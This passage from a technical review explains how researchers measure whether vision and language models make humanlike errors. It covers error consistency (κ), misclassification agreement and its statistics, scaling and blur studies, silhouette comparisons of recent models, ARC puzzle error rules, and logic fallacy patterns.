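The two columns use different images and species, so only comparisons within each column are informative. In the monkey data, the networks still resembled the monkeys less than the monkeys resembled each other, but the gap was smaller, and the networks no longer agreed with each other unusually often. The sample was small, with only two monkeys, and Qian and colleagues advise caution in applying the result to people.

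*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* reached a similar conclusion with a measure that is less sensitive to accuracy.

The measure in that 2023 paper is the average of two conditional probabilities, P(A|B) and P(not A|not B). If A is the set of images one observer gets right and B is the set the other gets right, independent observers score 0.5 whatever their accuracies. The machines' judgements matched those of other machines, even ones with different designs, more closely than they matched people's.

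### How many images a comparison needs

κ is also a noisy statistic. In the illustrative silhouette example, ten more agreements among the 200 images would raise κ from 0.17 to 0.27. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that researchers had often published κ values without any margin of error. They estimate the margin by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of trials at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, recalculating κ, and doing this thousands of times.

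In their simulations of two observers with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so 160 images would give a width of about 0.3 for a single pair. Averaging over several people narrows the interval. The cue-conflict experiment had 1,280 images, so its results are more precise than those for silhouettes.

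Near-perfect accuracy can also distort κ. If only one observer makes errors, κ is 0 no matter how many there are, and if neither does, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. When accuracy is high and there are few images, this biases estimates of κ downward. A very accurate model can therefore look unlike people because it has hardly any errors to compare.

Klein and colleagues also give κ a more intuitive meaning. Imagine that the network copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a random share of images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. If they are not, κ equals that share multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracies:

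2p₁(1 − p₁) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)],

where p₁ is the person's accuracy and p₂ the network's. For the silhouettes, the factor is 0.375 / 0.48 ≈ 0.78, so a κ of 0.17 corresponds to copying on about 21% of images. The factor is exactly 1 when the person is right on half the images, and κ then has the same meaning for every network, however accurate.

Klein and colleagues then reanalysed a larger comparison from 2021, in which people and 52 networks had classified images with 17 kinds of distortion. People still agreed with each other more than any network agreed with them. But the intervals of networks next to each other in the ranking always overlapped, so the data could not show which of the two made more humanlike errors. On Brain-Score, any of the top ten networks could have been the second best. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, and images hard enough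 to keep accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%.

### Comparing the wrong answers themselves

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that κ takes no account of what an observer mistook the image for. This is the main limitation of κ for the question of distance, and more images would not fix it. Suppose that a person and a network each label the same 100 photographs of dogs. The person calls ten huskies malamutes, and the network calls ten beagles foxhounds. All 20 errors are near misses, but they fall on different images, so κ is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11. By contrast, κ was 1 for the malamute and toaster labels described earlier, despite one distant error.

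Misclassification agreement does compare the wrong answers. Xu and colleagues (2024) apply the same formula to the images that both observers got wrong, and count a match when the two gave the same wrong answer. Chance agreement now depends on how often each observer gives each answer, because two observers who both tend to say "dog" when unsure will often match by accident. In the silhouette example, there were 31 images that both observers got wrong. If they gave the same wrong answer on 11 of these (35%) and chance would produce 10%, misclassification agreement would be (0.35 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.28.

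The method discards most of the data. Two observers with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be wrong on only two or three images in 1,000, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

Xu and colleagues therefore also proposed class-level error divergence, which works even when the two observers fail on different images or see different images. For each true category, it compares how the two observers' wrong answers are distributed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a person mislabels ten bears, eight as dogs and two as cats, and a network mislabels ten bears, five as dogs and five as chairs, the divergence is about 0.38, before a small adjustment for limited data. The overall score averages the divergence over all categories, giving more weight to those with more errors.

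These measures can disagree with κ in either direction. On a public set of distorted photographs, Xu and colleagues found pairs of observers with high κ but low misclassification agreement, mostly on images so distorted that both did badly. Other pairs had low κ but moderate or high misclassification agreement, mostly where both were accurate. In their 2026 study of the same photographs, Xu and colleagues showed that the type of distortion also matters. When contrast was very low, people largely agreed on which images they could recognise but rarely gave the same wrong answer. With the milder form of a distortion called Eidolon II, people's errors overlapped less, but when two people were both wrong, they very often gave the same answer.

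In their 2026 study, Xu and colleagues attribute shared wrong answers to "false leads", where a distortion hides the true object and makes the image look like another specific object. With mild distortions, some models came close to the human ceiling for misclassification agreement, so some of the same false leads seem to affect them. With severe distortions, people stop sharing false leads. In 11 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength, people did no better than guessing and their agreement with each other nearly vanished, so Xu and colleagues left those images out of their comparison of models.

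Like misclassification agreement, class-level error divergence ignores how far a wrong answer is from the target. If the network in the bear example had answered "elephant" instead of "chair", the divergence would be the same, although an elephant is much closer to a bear in any sensible category tree. A researcher could also measure distance by taking the images that both observers got wrong and looking up the severity of each wrong answer in the tree.

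The 16 categories in these experiments are too coarse for that to work well. A network that labels a husky "malamute" counts as correct, because both classes belong to "dog". Many of the confusions between similar things that Vasudevan and colleagues' panel found would not count as mistakes here. The remaining errors are confusions between broad categories, such as a bear and a chair, so they can't show what share of a model's errors are near misses.

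## How agreement with human errors changes as vision models improve

The networks in the 2020 comparison failed on the same images as people only slightly more often than chance would predict, and this overlap beyond chance was not reliably larger for the more accurate networks. Later models learned from hundreds of times as many images, and some learned from captions instead of category labels. The studies below test whether these changes made models more likely to fail on the same images as people.

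### Larger training sets

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. The models' training sets ranged from about 1 million to 1 billion images. The procedure was the same as in 2020, with each image on screen for 200 milliseconds. The images came in 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with increasing amounts of noise or blur.

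Training on more images improved accuracy more than any change of design did, and the best models beat people on most of the sets. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge images, cue-conflict images and blurred images), a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency (κ) with people almost perfectly, and the models with the most training data narrowed the gap. On the sketches, some of these models agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, the more accurate models had no higher κ with people.

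People were still more accurate than the models on the five sets where κ improved, but the models had become more accurate than people on the other twelve. This could explain part of the difference, because a gap in accuracy limits how high κ can be. That limit rises as a model approaches human accuracy and falls as the model moves further above it.

Training on a large amount of data was not enough to make errors humanlike. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people but had a low κ with them. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, came close to people on both measures. Noisy Student had learned from labels generated by another model, so Geirhos and colleagues checked whether better labels explained CLIP's success. They had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it handled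 altered images no better than one trained on the original labels. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own method performed very poorly. The method seemed to work only with CLIP's architecture, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other.

By 2025, blurred and noisy pictures were common in training data from the web. *LAION-C* therefore uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with small image patches. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials and averaged 47.0% correct. The best person scored 55.2%, and the best of 58 models scored 67.5%. κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 (0 to 0.4 in the main text), in the same range as for older models.

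*LAION-C* concludes that better performance now indicates less humanlike vision. Some models could still classify images in which patches hid almost the whole object, probably by using what remained of the background. But each image had only one human response, so agreement between two people can't be measured on this benchmark. A κ of 0.45 between a model and humans could be far below that agreement or close to it.

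### Why very high accuracy lowers agreement

Since κ is 0 when only one of two observers makes errors, it has to fall towards 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%.

For a person who gets 72% of the images right, the highest possible values are:

| Model accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated how closely a model could agree with the human responses from the 2021 benchmark. For each possible number of correct answers, they found which images a model should get right to maximize that agreement. The highest attainable average κ was 0.674, and reaching it required an accuracy of 0.67, which is lower than the human average of 0.72.

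The maximum is below 1 because people make different mistakes, so no single set of answers can match them all. It is well above 0.43, the average κ between two people, because a model could make the mistakes people share without those particular to each person. Suppose three people all miss the same 20 of 100 images, and each also misses 10 that the other two get right. Any two of them have a κ of 0.52. A model that misses only the 20 shared images has a κ of 0.74 with each person.

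### What blurring the images shows

Arithmetic doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Wolff and colleagues took OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open version of CLIP, and changed nothing but its input. Blurring the test images made its errors considerably more like people's:

| Observer | κ with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.26 | 80% |
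| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 72% |

At accuracies of 78% and 72%, κ could be as high as 0.84, so the difference in average accuracy can't explain OpenCLIP's original 0.28. If we treat agreement as copying a person's results on some images, blurring raised the share of images copied from about 26% to 37%. Both calculations are rough, because the benchmark averages κ over many conditions and the accuracy gap is wider in some of them. For example, κ can't exceed 0.20 where people get 50% right and a model gets 90%.

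Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring works because it gives the model roughly what a person takes in. In 200 milliseconds, the eye and the first stages of visual processing pass on little fine detail. A filter based on measurements of human contrast sensitivity raised κ to 0.365, almost as much as the best blur. An algorithm that searched for the best filter also produced a kind of blur, with a κ of 0.38, but the researchers fitted and tested that filter on the same images.

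Shrinking each picture to 64 × 64 pixels first raised OpenCLIP's κ to 0.35. The previous record, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. They suggested that learning to generate images might have made its errors humanlike, but Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels, so the OpenCLIP result weakens that explanation.

Blurring the images raised agreement with human errors (κ) for almost every model tested, but beyond a certain point more blur lowered it again. Part of the gap between models and people in these experiments therefore comes from giving models detail that people had no time to see. Wolff and colleagues still expect a deeper trade-off between accuracy and agreement with human errors, because a model that is much more accurate than people must be using information that people don't.

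### Images that are equally hard for people

The effect of a distortion on agreement also depends on how hard it makes the images. Xu and colleagues compared 31 models using their scale of human difficulty. To place a distortion on the scale, they convert each accuracy *a* to log-odds, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), and calculate

score = (mean log-odds with the distortion − mean log-odds without it) / standard deviation without it.

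Undistorted images had mean log-odds of about 2.14 (89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 75% (log-odds 1.10) scores about −3.7 because it is about 3.7 standard deviations below that mean. One that lowers accuracy to 50% (log-odds 0) scores about −7.6. A statistical clustering method sorted the distortions into four groups, from nearly normal images to unrecognisable ones.

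Xu and colleagues then scored each model by dividing its agreement with people by people's agreement with each other on the same images, averaging across κ and misclassification agreement. With moderate distortions, vision-language models and convolutional networks ranked above vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate on clear images. With severe distortions, vision-language models and transformers ranked about equally, both above convolutional networks. The convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise.

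Vision-language models were the most consistently humanlike of the three families, but overall no model approached the human ceiling. Language was not necessarily the cause of their lead, because they had also learned from far larger datasets. All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers had learned only from ImageNet.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Some recent commercial models have reached the human ceiling on one small test. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments, for which they had ten people's answers. The average κ between two people, which is the human ceiling, was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and four of those matched or exceeded the ceiling. The median κ of the other thirty was 78% of the ceiling.

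| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people | Matches people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 86.5% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 | 73.8% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 83.8% | 0.365 | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 68.8% |
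| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 76.2% | 0.218 | 66.2% |

The last column gives some information about the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 named 62 silhouettes correctly but matched people's most common answer on 65, so on at least three images it gave the same wrong answer that people most often gave. SigLIP was right on 67 and matched people on 60, so it was right on at least seven images where the most common human answer was wrong.

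The paper's title overstates the trend. Across all 45 models, higher accuracy went with slightly higher κ (rank correlation 0.38). Athreya and Malladi show that κ depends on the covariance between a model's correct answers and the share of people who got each image right. They conclude that accuracy and κ can vary independently. This is roughly true at the accuracies in this test but not near 100%, where a model's results hardly vary from image to image.

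Claude Opus 4.6's κ of 0.589 does not mean that it is more humanlike than people, since the most typical person scored 0.616 when Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine. The margins of error are also wide because there were only 80 images, which may be why κ was lower for both Claude Opus 4.5 (0.431) and 4.7 (0.329). The silhouettes have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

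Most of the studies above compare models with people who saw each image only briefly. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and read a question about it either before or after seeing it. The study used 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers.

| Viewing time | Question first shown | Human accuracy | κ between one person and the majority of the others |
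|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Self-paced | After the image | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Self-paced | Before the image | 81.0% | 0.63 |

The highest agreement (κ) between any of the 20 models and the majority of people was about 0.4. That is close to the agreement among people who viewed the images briefly, but well below the agreement among people who worked at their own pace. People with more time make fewer errors, and their remaining errors are more alike. A model can therefore look more humanlike when its score is compared with agreement among people who had only a brief view.

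How much a model's errors overlapped with people's also depended on how long the people had viewed the image. Six of the models were dual encoders such as CLIP, which process the image and the text separately and pick the best match. Their errors overlapped most with those of people who only glimpsed the image. The other fourteen were autoregressive models, which pass the image and the question together to a language model. Eleven of these overlapped most with people who viewed the image at their own pace. The most accurate, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 93.5% correctly, and its errors still overlapped most with those of people who had read the question first and viewed the image at their own pace.

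The autoregressive models were also more accurate than the dual encoders (66–94% against 57–64%), so Kang and colleagues tested whether accuracy explained the difference. They shuffled each model's correct answers among questions that people found about equally hard. For nine of the fourteen autoregressive models, the real errors were more like those of unhurried viewers than the shuffled errors were. They also made 16 pairs of one autoregressive model and one dual encoder, and dropped questions until both models in a pair were equally accurate. In just six of these pairs, the autoregressive model still best matched people who had read the question first and taken their time. Accuracy therefore explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

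Instructing models to imitate people did not have the same effect as these differences in design. Kang and colleagues asked twelve models to predict what a person would answer after, for example, seeing an image for 80 milliseconds. The models changed between 9% and 60% of their answers, but their errors did not become more similar to people's errors.

### A study that finds steady improvement

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, reached a more optimistic result. They trained more than 600 models from scratch and varied the size of the model and the amount of data separately. Some models saw only one training image per category. The researchers then measured how well each model's pattern of confusions between objects correlated with the human pattern on 240 images. This similarity kept rising with training computation,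 along the curve

similarity = 1 − 1.4 × C<sup>−0.06</sup>,

where C is the number of training operations divided by 10<sup>13</sup>. The curve gives a similarity of about 0.30 for 10<sup>18</sup> operations and 0.54 for 10<sup>21</sup>.

The curve approaches a perfect score of 1 very slowly. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 13% of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. The prediction of a perfect score assumes the curve keeps its shape far beyond the models that Gokce and Schrimpf trained. Their models' similarity to recordings from the visual areas of the brain levelled off at about 0.48.

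This result is compatible with the weaker trends elsewhere. A model can confuse the same categories as people do but on different images, so it could do well on this measure and still have a low κ. Many of the 600 models were also small or had little training data, and such models can improve a lot on this measure by becoming more accurate. The 2021 comparison found the same steady improvement on the five sets of images where people still did better than the models.

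### Data, language, size and accuracy

More training data has the best-supported effect, at least while models are less accurate than people. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated how to divide extra computation between data and model size to raise a combined score for behaviour and four brain areas. The best amount of data grew as the 0.7 power of computation, and the best model size as the 0.3 power. The content of the data also matters. Geirhos and colleagues found less agreement between two copies of the same network trained on very different images than between two different networks trained on the same images.

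Models trained on language often make more humanlike errors, but language training is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. In the silhouette test, the four encoders trained on images paired with text had κ values from 0.216 to 0.453, while DINOv2, trained on images alone, reached 0.441. The comparisons between families also don't control for the amount of training data, so they can't isolate the effect of language.

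Size seems to help modestly. The silhouette results include several families that come in different sizes:

| Family | κ with people, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| SmolVLM (256 million and 2 billion parameters) | 0.248, 0.303 |
| Qwen2-VL (2 and 7 billion parameters) | 0.333, 0.391 |
| GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 | 0.292, 0.395, 0.470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 0.324, 0.344, 0.372 |
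| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 0.427, 0.441, 0.431 |

κ rose with size in four of the five families, though most of the steps are too small to trust with 80 images. The companies don't disclose the sizes of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, so their order here follows the product tiers. Larger models were usually more accurate as well, which makes it hard to credit size itself. In the 2024 experiments, where training was more controlled, the benefit of adding parameters levelled off when the amount of data stayed fixed.

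As a model's accuracy rises towards human accuracy, its agreement with human errors tends to rise too. Once the model is more accurate than people, further gains lower the highest agreement score (κ) it can reach. If κ then falls, the reason may be only that the model has stopped making some of the errors people make. Its remaining errors are not necessarily milder, since the severity of ImageNet networks' mistakes hardly changed as their accuracy rose in the 2010s.

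## Wrong answers in reasoning tasks, compared rule by rule

When an observer gets a reasoning puzzle wrong, researchers can look for a rule that would produce the wrong answer, then measure how far that rule is from the correct one. A wrong image label gives them little evidence of how the observer chose it.

The most detailed comparison of this kind uses ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. Each puzzle usually comes with two to five example pairs. Solvers fill in the answer grid cell by cell instead of choosing from a list, so they can be wrong in an almost unlimited number of ways.

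### Comparing the finished grids

In *H-ARC*, 1,729 people attempted the 800 public puzzles, with about ten people per puzzle and up to three attempts each. On the first attempt, they solved 59.9% of the 400 training puzzles and 47.8% of the harder evaluation puzzles. The two AI systems, built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, solved 38.5% and 19.3% of the evaluation puzzles on the first attempt, far below what current models achieve.

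That study measured error distance as the share of cells that differ between a wrong grid and the correct one. The distance averaged 0.19 for people and for both machine systems. But human and machine errors on the same puzzle differed from each other in about 0.25 of the cells. This figure would be 0 if the errors were identical and about 0.38 if their wrong cells never overlapped, so the errors overlapped only partly.

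*H-ARC* doesn't report how much one person's wrong grid differs from another's, so the 0.25 can't show whether machines differ from people more than people differ among themselves. The comparison also left out grids of the wrong size, which made up about 27% of people's wrong answers on the evaluation puzzles, compared with 8% and 10% for the two systems. Leaving them out probably makes people's errors look closer to the target than they were.

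### Recovering the rule behind a wrong answer

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, measure distance between rules instead of grids. They treat a wrong answer as the output of a correct program with a few faulty lines, much as earlier researchers had explained children's arithmetic mistakes as bugs in a correct procedure. They first set aside wrong answers that probably didn't come from a wrong rule, such as blank grids, copies of a grid on the screen, and near misses with only one or two wrong cells, which are often misclicks. Then they follow three steps for each remaining wrong answer:

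1. They take a program that solves the puzzle, written in a small language of 160 operations such as "rotate" and "recolour". A person wrote the programs for the training puzzles, and a language model wrote those for the evaluation puzzles.
2. They show a language model this program, the puzzle and the wrong answer, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program gives the wrong answer. It gets five tries with a limit of two lines, five with four lines and five with eight.
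3. They delete any lines that no longer affect the output and run the edited program. They keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer, allowing for one or two stray cells in grids of ten cells or more.

The last step protects the method from plausible but false explanations, since a program either produces the wrong grid or doesn't.

One training puzzle shows how this works. Its rule is to arrange four copies of the input in a square, turning each copy 90 degrees further clockwise than the last. Take a smaller version in which letters stand for colours and the input has two rows, A B and C D. A program for the rule can have six lines:

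1. Turn the input by 90 degrees.
2. Turn the input by 180 degrees.
3. Turn the input by 270 degrees.
4. Put the input and the result of line 1 side by side, as the top half.
5. Put the results of lines 3 and 2 side by side, as the bottom half.
6. Stack the two halves.

People's most frequent wrong answers included tiling the unchanged input four times and using mirror images instead of turned copies. Two changes to the program produce the tiled answer. Line 4 must put the input beside itself, and line 6 must stack the top half on itself. The other four lines then have no effect, so the program can be reduced to two lines. The mirrored answer also takes two changes, making line 1 a left-right reflection and line 3 a top-bottom reflection. Line 2 can stay, because reflecting a grid both ways is the same as turning it by 180 degrees.

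| | Correct answer | Tiled | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A B C A | A B A B | A B B A |
| Row 2 | C D D B | C D C D | C D D C |
| Row 3 | B D D C | A B A B | C D D C |
| Row 4 | A C B A | C D C D | A B B A |
| Wrong cells | 0 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Edited lines | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Length of program | 6 lines | 2 lines | 6 lines |

Both errors are two edits from the correct program, but the tiled answer has three times as many wrong cells as the mirrored one. It also doesn't transform the copies at all, while the mirrored answer transforms them incorrectly. The edit count doesn't reflect this difference, but LeGris and colleagues mostly compare program lengths, which do distinguish the two errors.

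### The rules behind people's errors

The method reproduced 52.5% of people's remaining wrong attempts on the training puzzles and 46.2% on the evaluation puzzles. The simplest program that reproduced a wrong attempt needed an average of 2.84 edits. When LeGris and colleagues tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million changes, they reproduced only 25.8% of the wrong attempts on the training puzzles. Many human errors therefore take more than one edit to reproduce.

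On the training puzzles, the programs behind people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. Part of this difference comes from the method, which can shorten a program but never lengthen it. To control for this, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers, and the resulting programs were 5.2% shorter. The remaining 13.9 percentage points suggest that people oversimplify.

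People's wrong rules also often fit some of the evidence. In another puzzle, the solver has to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the reproduced errors fitted some but not all of the examples. Another 1.7% fitted every example but gave a different answer from the official one, so they are arguably not errors of reasoning.

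A language model also sorted people's errors on the training puzzles by type. In 45.2% of them, the person seemed to have used the right operation with the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. In 11.9%, they left out part of the rule, and 22.3% fit none of the seven types.

Models find people's wrong answers hard to spot, which also suggests that these answers are close to the intended ones. In *PotARCin* (2026), models had to judge whether a proposed answer to an ARC-type puzzle was correct. People's wrong answers were generally the hardest to reject, harder than artificial errors such as flipped colours. *PotARCin* attributes this to people applying a related but incorrect rule or making subtle slips.

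### How the errors change with capability

LeGris and colleagues ran two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, ten times on each training puzzle. GPT-OSS-120B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering, and they used all three. Comparing these settings shows the effect of scaling reasoning effort while the model stays the same. Qwen was more accurate despite having fewer total parameters, so the comparison between the two models is one of capability, not size.

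| | Accuracy | Near misses, as a share of wrong grids | Wrong answers reproduced | Shortening beyond the control (points) | Reproduced errors that fit at least one example | Reproduced errors of no known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 4.4% | 52.5% | 13.9 | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 10.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 41% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 7.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 40% | 10% |
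| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 4.2% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 21% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 2.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 16% | 33% |

As accuracy rises, the models' remaining errors move closer to the target on almost every measure. A larger share are near misses and a smaller share are idiosyncratic. They also simplify the rule less and fit more of the examples. In the ImageNet networks of the 2010s, by contrast, mistakes became less frequent but no less severe.

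The figures in the table could partly reflect which puzzles each model got wrong, because a weak model fails on easy puzzles that a strong one solves. LeGris and colleagues checked this on 56 puzzles where people and every version of the models had made at least one error. The trend was steeper on these puzzles. The programs behind GPT-OSS's errors were 29.3% shorter than the control programs at low effort, 23.3% shorter at medium and 18.6% shorter at high. Those behind Qwen's errors were 11.9% shorter.

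On three of the measures, people scored close to GPT-OSS at medium effort, which was also closest to them in accuracy. The two more accurate versions had a larger share of near misses than people did, and about 40% of their wrong rules fitted at least one example, compared with 24% of people's. On these measures, the strongest models' errors were closer to the target than human errors. The comparison is rough, because people's errors were on different puzzles and included second and third attempts. It also leaves out program-edit distance, because LeGris and colleagues report the average number of edits for people but not for models.

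More capable models also made errors that were harder to tell from human ones. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to identify whether a person or a model had made an error, based on which operations the edited program had gained or lost. A classifier's score is the probability that, given one human and one model error on the same puzzle, it correctly picks out the model's, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.74 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS at low effort and about 0.68 at medium. At high effort and for Qwen, they were 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing. However, the classifiers had 991 errors to learn from at low effort and only 197 for Qwen, which may explain part of the drop.

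The models' errors still involved added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, more often than people's did (between 10% and 16% of errors, compared with about 5%). People skipped a single drawing or colouring step more often than the models did.

### Similar errors on different puzzles

People and models mostly fail on different puzzles, although their wrong rules look alike. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 training puzzles by how often people solved them and by how often each model version did. The rank correlation between people and models was only 0.30 to 0.34, whatever the model's accuracy, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models.

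The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Three of the four versions are the same model at different settings, so they should tend to fail on the same puzzles. Only about 12 people tried each puzzle, so the human success rates are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. The study reports no human ceiling, such as the correlation between the success rates of two groups of people.

When Qwen and a person both got a puzzle wrong, their errors were hard to tell apart, but a person's difficulty with a puzzle did little to predict whether Qwen would fail on it. Someone who checks a model's work only where people usually struggle would miss many humanlike errors.

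### The errors that the method misses

About half of all the wrong answers have no matching program, and these may be the strangest ones. The method searches only near the correct program, so it finds only errors fairly close to that program. The errors it misses might need more edits or follow no coherent rule. The method also tends to miss rules more complicated than the correct one, because edits replace lines and never add any.

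The unreproduced errors limit what we can conclude from the trend with capability. About 10% of Qwen's reproduced errors were of no known type, compared with 33% for GPT-OSS at low effort. If the unreproduced errors were all of known types, the shares of all wrong answers that were of no known type would be about 5% and 21%. If none were, the shares would be 53% and 58%, a difference of about 5 percentage points instead of 16.

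An error that can be reproduced in a few edits isn't necessarily close to the target either. An edit to the last line can replace the whole program with a single operation, such as flipping the input. In one evaluation puzzle, a single edit made fourteen lines irrelevant. This may be why the method reproduced the most errors for the weakest version, whose wrong rules were the crudest.

The analysis excluded two groups of errors. The first was near misses, the errors closest to the target. Excluding them removed more errors from the stronger models, so the trend is probably stronger than the program lengths suggest. The second was failures that produced no valid grid, because the model ran out of room to reason or gave an answer that software couldn't read. These made up 36% of GPT-OSS's failures at high effort, 15% of Qwen's, and only 2% at medium and low effort. Their distance from the target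 can't be measured, though a person checking the work would notice them immediately.

The edited program may not be the rule that the solver used, because different programs can produce the same grid. To test this, LeGris and colleagues generated 148 wrong answers from programs with known faults. The method found a program for all but one, but it recovered the original faulty program only about two-thirds of the time and identified the right type of error in at most 76% of cases.

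One could instead ask solvers for their rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked models to describe the rule in words along with each answer to ConceptARC puzzles. But the human descriptions came only from puzzles that people had solved, so we can't use them to compare the rules behind human and model errors.

### Fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts

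Logic problems allow a different test, because psychologists have theories about which wrong conclusions people will draw. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason by raising questions and looking for answers. According to the theory, people treat an "either-or" statement as a question with several possible answers. When they get new information, they keep the answer that matches it best and drop the others, sometimes too early.

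The following problem shows the effect:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said yes. The second statement mentions a king, which matches the first possibility, so they forget the second possibility. But suppose John has a queen, Peter has a jack, Sally has a king and Mary has no ace. Both statements are then true, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

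Richardson and colleagues used software that implements the theory to generate 383 problems of this general kind, with invented subjects such as alchemy and newly discovered planets. They asked 38 models what, if anything, follows. Another program checked whether each conclusion was logically valid and, if not, whether it was the fallacy the theory predicts. A model's humanlike share of errors is the percentage of its invalid answers that are predicted fallacies. For example, a model with 60 predicted fallacies among 200 invalid answers has a share of 30%.

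This share rose with capability, as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers (rank correlation 0.36). For the 19 models with an estimate of training compute, a measure of scale, the correlation was 0.49. Accuracy averaged 40.6% and had almost no correlation with capability (−0.04). An earlier study by two of the same researchers found a similar trend among OpenAI's models.

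A correlation of 0.36 is weak, accounting for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks. The 38 models are also not independent cases, since many come from the same few developers. The share of all answers that were predicted fallacies showed no clear relation to capability. So there is some evidence that more capable models' errors are more humanlike, but not that these models commit human fallacies more often.

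The choice of problems also limits the result. The software kept only problems for which the theory predicts that people will commit a fallacy, and a model's errors on ordinary reasoning problems could be quite different. Richardson and colleagues didn't give these 383 problems to people. The humanlike answers are the theory's predictions, and some of the problems are more complicated than the one about Mary's ace.

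The lack of improvement in accuracy is also hard to interpret. "Nothing follows" counts as a correct answer, so a model that often gives this answer can score well without reasoning well. The sample prompts include an instruction to answer immediately, which may have held back models that do better when they reason before answering. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

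Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the statements, which doesn't affect what follows logically but does change people's answers. In the problem about Mary, people who heard about Sally's king first would have no set of possibilities to narrow down. Depending on the model, 20% to 88% of fallacies became correct answers after the reversal, and the effect was statistically significant for most models. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the study doesn't report rerunning the problems in their original order.

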